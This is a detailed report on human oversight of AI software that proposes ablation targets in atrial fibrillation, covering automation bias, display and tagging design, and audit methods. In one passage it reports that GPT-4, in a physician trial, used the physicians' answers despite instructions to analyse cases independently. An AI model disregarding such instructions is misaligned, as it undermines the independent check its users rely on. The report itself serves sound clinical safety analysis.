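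Vaishya and Vaish observe that a navigation system shows surgeons where an implant is, while an AI system may recommend where it should be. An anatomical overlay is similar to a navigation system because it labels a structure and leaves the surgeon to decide where to cut. A dispersion tag similarly labels a pattern, but operators treat it as a proposal because they have no other reason to look for that pattern.

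### Outlines for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy software can outline organs and tumours on a planning scan, and the clinician corrects the outlines before anyone calculates the radiation dose. As in ablation, software proposes a region and a person approves it before energy destroys tissue. But the clinician reviews the outline with no patient on the table, colleagues can also check it, and if treatment takes many sessions, the team can correct the plan partway through.

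How much a reviewer can contribute depends on whether the outlined structure has a visible edge. Anyone trained to read the scan can see whether the outline of the spinal canal follows the bone, but the arrhythmia targets on which electrophysiologists agreed so poorly have no such edge. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer who could correct a badly drawn canal would have little basis for moving the target. This comparison of working conditions can't show how often reviewers miss a misplaced outline, but it suggests that extra time would help ablation operators mainly with questions that can be answered from the recording.

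### How the settings compare with ablation

| Setting | Time pressure | Can the clinician check the advice? | Feedback | Can the clinician undo the act? | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated intensive care | None in the study; often high on a real ward | Extreme doses, yes; small errors, no | On a real ward, blood pressure responds quickly, but the best dose remains unknown | Partly; the dose can change every hour | Nurse, and a senior physician on request |
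| Live thyroid ultrasound | Ten minutes per patient in the study | Partly, by taking another view | Biopsy, if the patient has one | Yes; the advice affects a test | One person scanning |
| Colonoscopy | Moderate; the instrument keeps moving | Usually, by looking closer | Laboratory report on removed polyps; little on missed ones | No, but the bowel usually heals | Endoscopist and assistants |
| Gallbladder surgery | Moderate, and high if there is bleeding | Often, by exposing more anatomy or using dye | An injury usually becomes apparent, sometimes late | No; a cut duct needs repair | Full operating team |
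| Radiotherapy outlines | Low | Visible organs, yes; arrhythmia targets, mostly no | Slow and hard to trace to one outline | Not the dose already given | Several people can review the plan |
| AF ablation | Seconds per site, for hours | Signal quality, yes; the pattern, partly; its role in AF, no | Almost none for any one site | No | Operator, engineer and nurses |

The ultrasound finding should carry over most directly, because it concerns the software's dependence on its input and would hold for any program that reads a signal from a hand-held or hand-steered instrument. But a study of five patients' necks can't show how large the effect is in the atrium. It may be smaller there if operators record several samples at each site, or larger because the rhythm changes between samples.

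The intensive-care result probably carries over to proposals whose danger is visible. Operators already worry about the oesophagus and should refuse most tags that threaten it, particularly if they have thought about the site before the coloured tag appears. Because they have seconds to decide rather than minutes, they would probably miss more than the 17% of unsafe recommendations that the physicians let through. The study gives no reason to expect that operators would refuse a harmless-looking tag on tissue that doesn't matter, and such tags could make up most of the unnecessary lesions.

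In both the thyroid and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, only the less experienced clinicians responded to the software, and this probably holds for ablation too. The relevant experience would be with dispersion, though, so even a senior operator who is new to it could respond like a beginner. Software is also likely to increase unnecessary ablation, as it did unnecessary polyp removals, but not by the same amount, because polyps and dispersed regions differ in how often a marked one deserves treatment. The evidence on lost skill is too inconsistent to generalize from.

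Two junior physicians giving in to the nurse is too small a number to support a firm conclusion, but similar situations occur in the ablation laboratory. The nurse in the simulation followed a script and had no special knowledge of the AI. An engineer who runs the software every day and remarks that a tag looks convincing would probably be harder to resist.

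## Display and workflow choices that help or hinder judgement

A hospital can influence what operators see on the screen, when they see it, and who turns a proposal into a tag. The manufacturer controls the rest of the display. No published experiment appears to have compared these choices during ablation, so the evidence comes from people reading X-rays, diagnosing written cases and, in one experiment, choosing ingredients for a meal.

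### Judging before the colour appears

Before recording anything, the operator first has to choose whether to keep the software's output in view while reading the traces. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An operator who sees a site marked red while still settling the catheter may look only for a reason to disagree with the software, and usually not find one.

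Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of preventing this with 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice in one version, click a button to see it in another, and wait 30 seconds for it in the third. The researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking. For comparison, other versions showed the advice and an explanation immediately, or gave no advice.

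When the advice was wrong, participants who saw it immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% with the forcing measures and 49% without any AI. The forcing measures therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three measures didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a delay.

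Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy (57% against 56%). Because three-quarters of the advice was right, this implies that participants did slightly worse with correct advice when they had to think first. A rough calculation puts the drop at about five percentage points. Participants found the forcing versions more complex to use.

Specialists reacted in the same direction but less strongly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight had to record their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On the findings where radiologists seldom disagree, the first group was more accurate than the second when the AI was right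 (96% against 94%) and less accurate when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%), though such small differences could be due to chance.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their own in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The dermatologists described earlier also answered first and then rejected most of the corrections they were offered. Answering first took the radiologists no longer, although reading speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the other group may have spent time considering the AI's answers more carefully.

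A trial with physicians found some benefit from seeing the advice early. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 American physicians worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting the AI first gave an advantage of about nine points. The investigators planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians, so the trial mostly measured how much good advice the physicians followed.

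The AI also seems to have been anchored by the physician's answers when it received them first. The transcripts suggested that it used them in its analysis, despite instructions to analyse each case independently. Ablation software doesn't receive the operator's opinion, so its answer should be independent of that opinion, though it still depends on where the operator chooses to record.

In these experiments, people who formed their own opinion first were less influenced by advice, whether it was good or bad. Whether this helps depends on who is better at the task. VX1 labelled dispersion more accurately than electrophysiologists did, so an operator who has to judge dispersion before seeing VX1's colour would probably reject more correct labels than incorrect ones. The case is stronger for having operators commit first on what they are better placed to judge, namely whether the electrodes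 are touching the wall, whether the traces are readable and whether a lesion at that spot would be safe. The intensive-care physicians who planned their own doses before seeing the AI's refused most of the dangerous doses it recommended. Nobody has tested dividing the judgements this way in ablation.

### Hiding the overlay

A laboratory could arrange this partly with equipment it already has. The software's computer has its own display, so staff could keep the results off the operator's screens until the operator has said "readable" or "poor contact". They would also have to silence any sound cue, and the engineer, who can see the colour, would have to say nothing until the operator had spoken.

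Pausing for five seconds at each of 100 recording positions would add about eight minutes to mapping, which is a lot beside the 14 minutes that Nair and colleagues needed to map both atria. The catheter may also drift during the pause, so that the operator and the software judge different recordings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can add to mental load and make performance worse. An operator could limit these problems by hiding the overlay only near vulnerable structures, or at a random sample of sites.

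Letting the operator switch the overlay on when they want it is easier, and Buçinca and colleagues' button worked about as well as their other measures. But their participants considered one picture at a time, and an operator with dozens of sites to record would probably switch the overlay on at the start and leave it on.

### One red level in place of two colours

The operator has to decide how much weight to give the colour on the display. AF-Xplorer II uses a single red where the earlier scheme used orange for a high likelihood of dispersion and red for a very high one. Volta Medical states in the FDA summary that the new colour scheme has "no impact on the clinical decision making".

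The evidence in the summary doesn't test that statement. Experts compared automatic maps with manual ones and assessed the highly stable tags on two-dimensional maps that the software had generated in a simulated environment. Both exercises concern whether a map looks right, not whether the new display would change an operator's decision to recheck, ablate or leave a site during a procedure.

Fogliato and colleagues' X-ray study gives one reason to expect some effect. In the study, a red triangle appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. The radiologists could also see the exact percentage, so the triangle added no information. Among those who saw the AI's output from the start, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59% to 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. Among those who answered first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Some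 of the increase would have happened anyway, because a more confident AI is more often right, but the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the triangle itself accounted for a jump of 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second.

This is only indirect evidence about AF-Xplorer II, because the radiologists saw either a flag or no flag, whereas the formerly orange sites already had a colour. If a stronger colour has the same effect as adding a flag, operators will treat doubtful sites more like certain ones now that both are red.

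The other reason is that two colours could help an operator choose which tags to recheck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old display gave 20 red tags, two of them wrong, and 20 orange tags, eight of them wrong. An operator with time to recheck half the tags would choose the orange ones and so recheck eight of the ten errors. With 40 identical red tags, a random half would include only five errors on average. Even if, as Volta Medical argues, people used to tag both colours alike, the single colour removes this guidance, because an operator can tag a site and still doubt it later. The summary gives no error rate for either colour, so nobody outside the company can say how much guidance the old colours offered.

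The stability gauge ranks the red sites by how consistent the dispersion is, not by how likely it is. A site where the classifier is moderately confident in every sample could fill the gauge, while a site where it is very confident in some samples but not in others could leave it half empty. Data would be needed to show which of these sites is more likely to be a labelling error, and it is unknown which is more likely to sustain AF.

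The gauge also seems inconsistent with the claim of no impact. If operators use it to thin out a crowded map, as Volta Medical intends, they will ablate fewer or different sites, which changes a clinical decision. The change might be good, since extra scar carries risk. The company could test the claim by having operators plan the ablation for the same recorded cases under both displays, in random order, and comparing the tissue they chose to destroy.

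More detail doesn't always improve judgement. Some of the meal participants also saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only an explanation. A busy operator who sees "90% likely" on an ablation map might take it to refer to the source of the AF, when it refers to the pattern. Two colours with a published error rate for each would probably be more useful than a percentage that changes several times a minute.

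In a study of an autism-screening tool, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians could move a slider to make the software's labelling stricter or more lenient and watch the labels change. With a similar slider, an ablation operator could tighten the threshold and see which tags disappeared first. However, operators may adjust it until the map agrees with what they expected.

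### Explanations that don't expose errors

Explanations are meant to help people catch mistakes by showing how the software reached its answer, but in the meal experiment they mostly failed to do so. The participants who found the right ingredient only 8% of the time had been shown an explanation. The simulated AI had overlooked the main ingredient, and its explanation gave sensible reasons for its substitute for a different one.

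Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom work through each explanation, and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. The intensive-care simulation fits this, because physicians didn't look at the explanations longer when the advice was unsafe. Jabbour's visual explanations brought no significant improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

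The autism tool shows how this can happen with highlighting, which would be the easiest kind of explanation for ablation software to provide. The tool underlined sentences in a child's record that matched diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees made the correct decision 69% of the time when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians did about as well either way (56% when it was right and 67% when it was wrong), and confidence was high in both groups whether or not the suggestion was right. The tool was wrong in only two cases, so the trainees' 0% is based on few decisions. But underlining draws attention to evidence for the suggestion and away from the rest of the record, so it does little to help someone find a reason to reject the suggestion.

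The format of an explanation also affects judgement. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy most, while a list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The ECG fellows, by contrast, did best with four suggestions, although their list always contained the right answer.

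Expertise seems to protect people from being misled by a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which such explanations reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. This protection presumably depends on knowing the subject well enough to notice an error in the explanation, and few operators know dispersion that well.

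For ablation, an explanation is useful if it makes a check quicker. The software could mark the activation time it assigned on each trace and show the cycle length it used. An operator could then quickly see that a mark falls on a burst of noise, or that the activations cover 75% of the cycle and not 94%. A coloured patch showing which part of the signal influenced the classifier most would be less useful, because it gives the operator nothing to compare with the definition of dispersion.

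### Warning cues and the 2026 trial

Another approach is to tell the user when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted as a preprint in June. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The investigators had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The group that also saw a warning cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

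The trial's registration, republished by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the cue's two parts. When physicians opened the panel with the recommendation, they first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, which reminded them that it makes mistakes. They also saw a coloured signal for that case next to the recommendation. The investigators chose the colour by averaging three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1).

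- Red meant that the mean was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but short of 100%.
- Green required 100%, and even then a standard caution stayed on the screen.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 80%. Ratings of 90, 70 and 65 average 75, so the signal would be red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 45 average about 82, so the signal would be orange, just as it would be for three ratings of 99. Averaging can therefore hide a very low rating from one model. A cue based on the lowest rating would catch it, but would also give more false warnings.

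The result is encouraging, but the 7.6-point gain doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the planted errors or made better use of the sound recommendations. The trial tested both parts of the cue together, so either might have produced most of the gain. Under the scoring rules in Syfrah (2026), the best final diagnosis earned 18 points and each correct supporting finding earned one, so a few changed diagnoses could account for much of the difference. The confidence interval includes benefits too small to matter.

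Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may well make the same mistake, and the signal would then be orange or green even though the advice was wrong. A physician who had learned to rely on the signal might check less carefully than one who had never seen it.

Ablation software could copy part of this. To give the general reminder, a manufacturer would need to know how often its current classifier agrees with experts on recordings from real procedures, preferably for each type of catheter. Volta Medical has published such a figure only for the first version of its software, from its own training recordings. The display would also have to make clear that even an up-to-date figure measures agreement on the label, not whether the site is a good target for ablation.

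To give a case-by-case signal, the software would need a second assessment to compare with its own. The previous version of AF-Xplorer already combined two kinds of classifier, and the software could warn the operator whenever they disagreed. But both were trained on the same experts' labels, so they would tend to repeat those experts' mistakes. A classifier trained by another company on other experts' labels would be a better check, though the two competitors would have to agree to it. A warning about the recording would be simpler and probably more valuable. The software could mark flat traces, noisy traces, and pairs that change colour from one sample to the next as "unreadable", a result it now lacks.

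None of these warnings could tell the operator that the tissue is irrelevant to the patient's AF.

The colours would also need some thought, because red meant "doubt this" in the trial but marks a likely target in AF-Xplorer II. A red warning beside a red signal would be confusing at best. Time is a bigger obstacle, since the physicians in the trial had about 12 minutes for each case, whereas an operator has seconds. If a warning appeared at every third site, operators would soon stop reading the warnings. Cosma and colleagues list alarm fatigue, delay and poor communication of uncertainty among the hazards that designers of live surgical guidance have to guard against.

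General reminders such as "check electrode contact" would probably achieve little. Penn LDI's *Heart Failure Patients May Get Sicker When the Rent Is Too High* summarises a review of 39 studies in which small changes to how choices were presented improved clinical decisions in 73% of cases. Changing the default worked best, while reminders alone did not significantly change what clinicians did.

### Automatic tags as a default

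The default matters most in tagging. If nobody reviews a proposal, manual tagging leaves it off the map and may miss a good target, while automatic tagging leaves it on and may keep a bad one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software proposes 50 sites in a procedure and the team is too busy to consider ten of them, eight of which are correctly labelled. Manual tagging leaves all ten off the map, which spares the patient two unjustified targets but misses eight sites that the strategy would have included. Automatic tagging puts all ten on the map. Which is better depends on how often dispersed tissue sustains AF and how much harm an extra lesion does, so automatic tagging isn't clearly the worse default. However, it leaves any labelling error to be noticed later, when the operator decides whether to ablate.

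A bad tag is hard to notice by the time the operator decides where to ablate. The mapping catheter has moved on, and the operator sees a tag on a model of the atrium instead of the live traces. Tags from a clean recording and from a loose electrode may look identical. Placing a tag by hand requires someone to look at the signal, at least briefly, while it is still live.

Requiring people to place tags by hand does not guarantee that they judge each proposal. The expert review found no significant deviation between automatic and manual maps, which suggests that the people tagging by hand rejected few of the software's proposals, though they had little reason to reject them in a bench test. In a real procedure, a tired engineer who clicks on every red signal would only add the risk of misplacing a tag, and automatic placement would be more accurate.

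A manufacturer could keep the accuracy of automatic tagging and still require a person to act at each site by having the software place a provisional tag, perhaps a hollow circle, that becomes solid only when a person confirms it. Unconfirmed tags would stay visible, so an overlooked site would remain on the map for the operator to judge. The tag could also store the 1.5 seconds of signal behind it for the operator to review before ablating. Confirmation would add one action at each site, and it could easily turn into a reflex. There seems to be no published test of such a design.

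### Who confirms a tag, and what gets written down

An engineer or a nurse usually works the keyboard, so the hospital has to decide whether that person may also approve the software's output.

One workable rule is that the engineer may mark a signal as unreadable, but only the electrophysiologist may turn a tag into a target. Anyone trained to read the traces can recognise an unreadable signal, whereas choosing a target depends on the anatomy and the patient. The engineer's rejections should stay on the map in some form so that the electrophysiologist can question them. Each person may assume that the other has looked, so having two people does not necessarily make the process safer. Saying the judgement aloud ("good contact, dispersed, near the oesophagus") makes it harder to skip. This proposal is based on what each person can see and know, and no study has compared it with the alternatives.

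People may also be less inclined to ask for help once they have committed to an answer. In the X-ray study, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI than those who saw its answers from the start. An operator who has overruled the software may also feel less need for a second opinion, so a rule about when to ask for one would be useful in hospitals where a second electrophysiologist is available.

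The last choice is what to record. A short reason for each change can provide information that final ratings alone don't. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's output, and gave a reason whenever they changed their rating or their confidence. When they changed the rating, their reasons were spread fairly evenly across the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The rating changes at least partly reflect a second look at the image, while the confidence changes look more like reassurance.

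In an ablation laboratory, four codes would probably be enough for a rejected proposal: poor signal, unsafe location, doubtful label, or some other reason to leave the tissue alone. Recording the reason would also make it easier to defend leaving a tagged site unablated. But if the team has to give a reason only for rejecting a proposal, accepting becomes easier, and the form will push people towards ablating. Also asking for a reason at a random sample of accepted sites would offset this and take less work than asking every time.

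### The choices compared

| Choice | Expected effect on judgement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator judges contact and safety before seeing the colour | Fewer lesions based on noise or in dangerous places | Weak and indirect; a simulated intensive-care ward |
| Operator judges dispersion before seeing the colour | Fewer wrong labels accepted, more right ones rejected | Moderate in other tasks; none in ablation |
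| One red level in place of orange and red | Harder to know which tags to recheck; doubtful sites may look certain | Weak; an X-ray study of a different kind of flag |
| Stability gauge | Fewer sites ablated on crowded maps; effect on errors unknown | Very weak; expert review of maps in a simulated setting |
| Explanations of the label | Little protection unless they make the traces quicker to check | Moderate that they often fail; mixed across formats |
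| Warning cue for doubtful labels | More scrutiny where it is needed, if warnings are rare and accurate | Promising; one trial of 72 physicians with written cases |
| Automatic tagging | Fewer missed or misplaced tags, more that nobody has examined | Weak; research on defaults in other clinical decisions |
| Provisional tags that a person must confirm | Accurate placement with a moment of checking, unless it becomes a reflex | None; reasoning only |
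| Only the electrophysiologist turns a tag into a target | The person who knows the patient makes the decision | None that compares it with other rules |
| Reasons recorded for rejections and some acceptances | Separates a second look from simple trust | Weak; radiology residents reading mammograms |

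## How a hospital can test whether its oversight works

To test whether its operators catch wrong proposals, a hospital has to compare each operator's judgement before seeing a proposal with their decision afterwards, and establish whether the proposal was right. Settling who confirms a tag and what the screen shows is not enough. Recording the decisions mostly takes discipline, but establishing whether a proposal was right is much harder in atrial fibrillation, which limits what any audit can show.

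No hospital appears to have published an audit of its oversight of ablation software, but researchers have worked out most of the steps for other clinical software.

### Recording each decision in order

The audit starts with a random sample of recording sites, perhaps ten per procedure, because questioning the operator at every site would take too long. If operators chose the sites, they would probably leave out the awkward ones. The sample should include sites that the software leaves uncoloured, because the hospital can't detect omission errors without them.

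At each sampled site, the engineer hides the software's colours and asks whether the traces show dispersion and whether the operator would ablate there. The operator must be free to answer "unreadable". The engineer records the answers with the time, then shows the software's output and asks both questions again. Afterwards, someone records whether the team ablated the site and, if it declined a proposal, why.

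The two questions need separate answers because advice can change one answer and not the other, as it did for the residents who recommended more treatment but read the ECG the same way. Festor and colleagues similarly asked physicians how far they agreed with the AI's dose and, separately, whether they would stop a machine from giving it, since a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

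Li and Wang also recommend keeping these records for thyroid software, with the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision all written down. Most laboratory research on reliance now collects an initial judgement too. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants answered before seeing the advice. The initial judgement also lets a hospital compare the combined performance of operator and software with the performance of each alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a stricter benchmark, the best result possible from combining the information the person and the AI each have.

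Asking operators to answer before they see the software's advice can change how they respond to it, so this kind of audit partly alters what it is meant to measure. A hospital can avoid this by showing the same recorded cases to one group of operators with the software's output and to another group without it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared advised and unaided clinicians in this way. When the AI suggested poor treatment plans for consideration, clinicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for clinicians without advice. This design needs more participants, and it can't show which individual decisions the advice changed.

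For each site, the engineer should also save the electrograms, the software version, the catheter type and the time since the procedure began. The hospital should keep these until the patient's follow-up ends, even after the AI Act's six-month minimum has passed.

### Four measures

Once reviewers have judged whether each proposal was right, the hospital can calculate:

- **Override rate:** proposals the operator rejected or changed, divided by all proposals.
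- **Share of wrong proposals accepted:** wrong proposals the operator accepted, divided by all wrong proposals.
- **Share of right proposals rejected:** right proposals the operator rejected, divided by all right proposals.
- **Weight of advice:** (final − initial) / (advice − initial), for decisions about a quantity.

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, because it needs no reviewers, but it is also the least informative. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Without knowing how many alerts were right, nobody can tell whether clinicians who override 96% of them are careless or sensibly ignoring a bad system.

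Weight of advice suits decisions about how much tissue to ablate. Suppose an operator plans to ablate 4 square centimetres, the software marks 10, and the operator ablates 7. The weight is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5, so the operator moved halfway to the software's suggestion. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means the operator adopted it fully. The weight exceeds 1 if the operator goes further than the software suggested, and is negative if the operator moves the other way. It is undefined when the plan and the proposal match, and when they nearly match, small changes in the ablated area can shift it a lot. For example, an operator who planned 9.5, saw 10 and ablated 11 would score 3.

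The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the formula for weight of advice upside down, which would turn the 0.5 into 2, so anyone setting up the calculation should check it. Weight of advice also doesn't show whether moving towards the software was a good idea. Two areas of equal size can lie in different places, so the hospital should compare them region by region.

As in the experiments, the share of wrong proposals accepted includes mistakes that operators would have made unaided. Comparing initial and final judgements separates these cases:

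| Initial judgement | Proposal | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The operator caught the software's mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | False conflict error: the operator gave way |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The software corrected the operator |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | True conflict error: the operator overruled good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation error: both made the same mistake |

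When the operator's initial judgement already agrees with the advice, as in the last row, nobody can infer whether the operator relied on the software (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). Two ratios summarise the operator's behaviour in the other cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines relative self-reliance as the proportion of correct initial decisions that people keep when the AI is wrong, and relative AI reliance as the proportion of wrong initial decisions that they correct when the AI is right. For the dermatologists described earlier, relative self-reliance was 85.6% and relative AI reliance was 10%.

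### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each judge the same 200 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and each team overrides 10.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Right proposals rejected | 8 of 180 (4%) | 0 of 180 (0%) |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 95% interval for wrong proposals accepted | 70–97% | 30–70% |

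A manager could not tell the teams apart from their override rates alone. Team A's overrides are hardly better than guesses. A team that rejected ten proposals at random would catch one wrong proposal on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. Team B rejected only wrong proposals, although it still accepted half of the wrong ones.

The hospital needs to report both how many wrong proposals the team caught and how many sound ones it rejected, because a team that rejected all 200 proposals would catch all 20 wrong ones but also reject 180 sound ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accordingly treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong.

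A hospital could use the initial judgements to choose a remedy for Team A. Suppose its operators had correctly judged eight of the 20 wrong proposals before seeing the colours, but then accepted six of those eight. Changing the display or the workflow could prevent at most those six mistakes. The operators would have made the other 12 anyway, and reducing those would take better training in reading dispersion or better software.

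With only 20 wrong proposals, the true rates are uncertain. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions that works with small samples. The simpler formula can give impossible answers, such as the interval of 87% to 103% that Festor and colleagues reported for the share of physicians whom the nurse failed to persuade. If Team A and Team B were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as theirs in only about one of 70 comparisons. But if the teams had accepted 14 and 10 wrong proposals, the difference could easily have been chance.

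A hospital would need roughly 100 wrong proposals to estimate how often one team catches them, to within about ten percentage points. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the team would have to review about 1,000 proposals. The hospital would actually need more, because sites in the same patient tend to be similar and so provide less information than sites in different patients.

False confirmation errors are even harder to measure. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that, before adopting a language model, hospitals compare its errors with those of unaided clinicians on the same cases. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, so the model is a weaker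 check than its accuracy suggests.

Amoei and colleagues suggest refusing a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. But at these error rates, a clinician and a model whose errors were unrelated would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. If the result is unclear, they say, the hospital should review more cases or restrict how it uses the tool. An ablation laboratory is unlikely to collect 20,000 expert judgements, so it will probably remain uncertain about shared errors.

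Reviewers can save some work by checking a sample of cases, provided the sample includes accepted proposals. If they looked only at Team A's overrides, they would find eight mistaken rejections and miss all 18 mistaken acceptances. They could instead review all ten overrides and a random 38 of the 190 accepted proposals, counting each of the 38 as five. They would expect to find three or four mistaken acceptances among the 38, which gives an estimate of 15 or 20 for all 190. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing clinical AI, weights its sampled cases in the same way. Sampling gives a wider interval than reviewing every case.

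### What an expert panel can settle

These calculations require knowing which 20 proposals were wrong. In ablation, experts can determine only whether the software labelled dispersion correctly. Auditing those labels is still a fair test of the software, because its indications for use, reproduced in Innolitics (2025), cover only helping to identify electrograms with dispersion.

A panel should judge sites without seeing the software's colours or the operator's decision. Li and Wang warn of incorporation bias, which arises when the result under test also helps to define the right answer. If a red signal leads panellists to call a site dispersed, the audit will make both the software and the operators who accepted its proposals look better than they are.

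*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* includes several other safeguards that a hospital could copy. All ten reviewers first rated the same 50 errors, which shows how much they agreed. In the main review, each reviewer receives cases in random order and can write their own correction before seeing the model's. A senior reviewer then checks a random tenth of the remaining cases. A hospital with three electrophysiologists couldn't do all of this alone and would do better to exchange recordings with another hospital. This would also stop colleagues from marking each other's work.

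Experts may disagree even on a simpler task. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, two cardiologists gave the same diagnosis for 66.3% of 190 people (kappa 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed on 80.0% of people with at least 67 recordings of adequate quality and 52.6% of those with fewer. Panellists may agree more often if they have more than the software's 1.5 seconds of signal.

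A longer recording could also change the answer. *Spatial and temporal variability of rotational, focal, and irregular activity* compared short maps of AF with 30-second maps. Five-second maps agreed moderately with the 30-second maps on irregular activity (kappa 0.66) but poorly on rotating activity (0.32). Kappa reached 0.8 after 12 seconds for irregular activity and 22 seconds for rotating activity. These patterns are not the same as dispersion, but the finding suggests saving 20 to 30 seconds of signal at each audited site. The panel can then judge whether the software labelled its own short sample correctly and, separately, whether the pattern lasted.

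Even a unanimous panel can't tell whether ablating the site would help, and its members may share the assumptions of the experts who trained the classifier. Repeating the recording wouldn't show whether ablation would help either, even though dispersion seems repeatable. *Comparison of artificial intelligence-adjudicated spatiotemporal dispersion in spontaneous vs. induced atrial fibrillation* divided the left atria of ten patients into 160 regions, and the results for spontaneous and induced AF differed in only five. This is reassuring about inducing AF for mapping, though regions this large can hide smaller differences.

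### Why patient outcomes are a poor test of oversight

A hospital should track patient outcomes whatever else it measures, because they matter most to patients. But outcomes are a weak test of oversight, because each patient has one main result after dozens of accepted and rejected proposals.

The patient numbers are also small. If AF returned in 15 of a hospital's 50 patients, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be 19% to 44%. With that much uncertainty, a real improvement in oversight could go undetected, and a change in the kind of patients the hospital treats could look like an improvement.

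Complications can be more informative when they can be traced to a specific place in the heart. If a patient returns with an atrial tachycardia, the operator can map it and may find that it circles a scar from an ablation the software proposed. This would identify a lesion that did harm, but it wouldn't prove that the proposal was wrong when the operator accepted it, because the lesion might also have removed a source of AF.

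### Planted errors and why they belong in simulation

When a hospital tests its oversight with a planted error, it already knows the right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing the judgement of AI systems in science, describes steps a hospital could adapt: establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing one known change. According to the protocol, using the method in patient care would require clinical cases and clinical reviewers.

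For ablation, the team could take a recording that the panel had judged not dispersed and change its colour to red. In another case, it could keep the signal and colour but move the site directly in front of the oesophagus, to test whether operators decline to ablate a correctly labelled site when it is dangerous. Half the operators would see the altered version of each case and half the original, with the groups swapping for the next case. Any consistent difference in their decisions would be due to the planted change.

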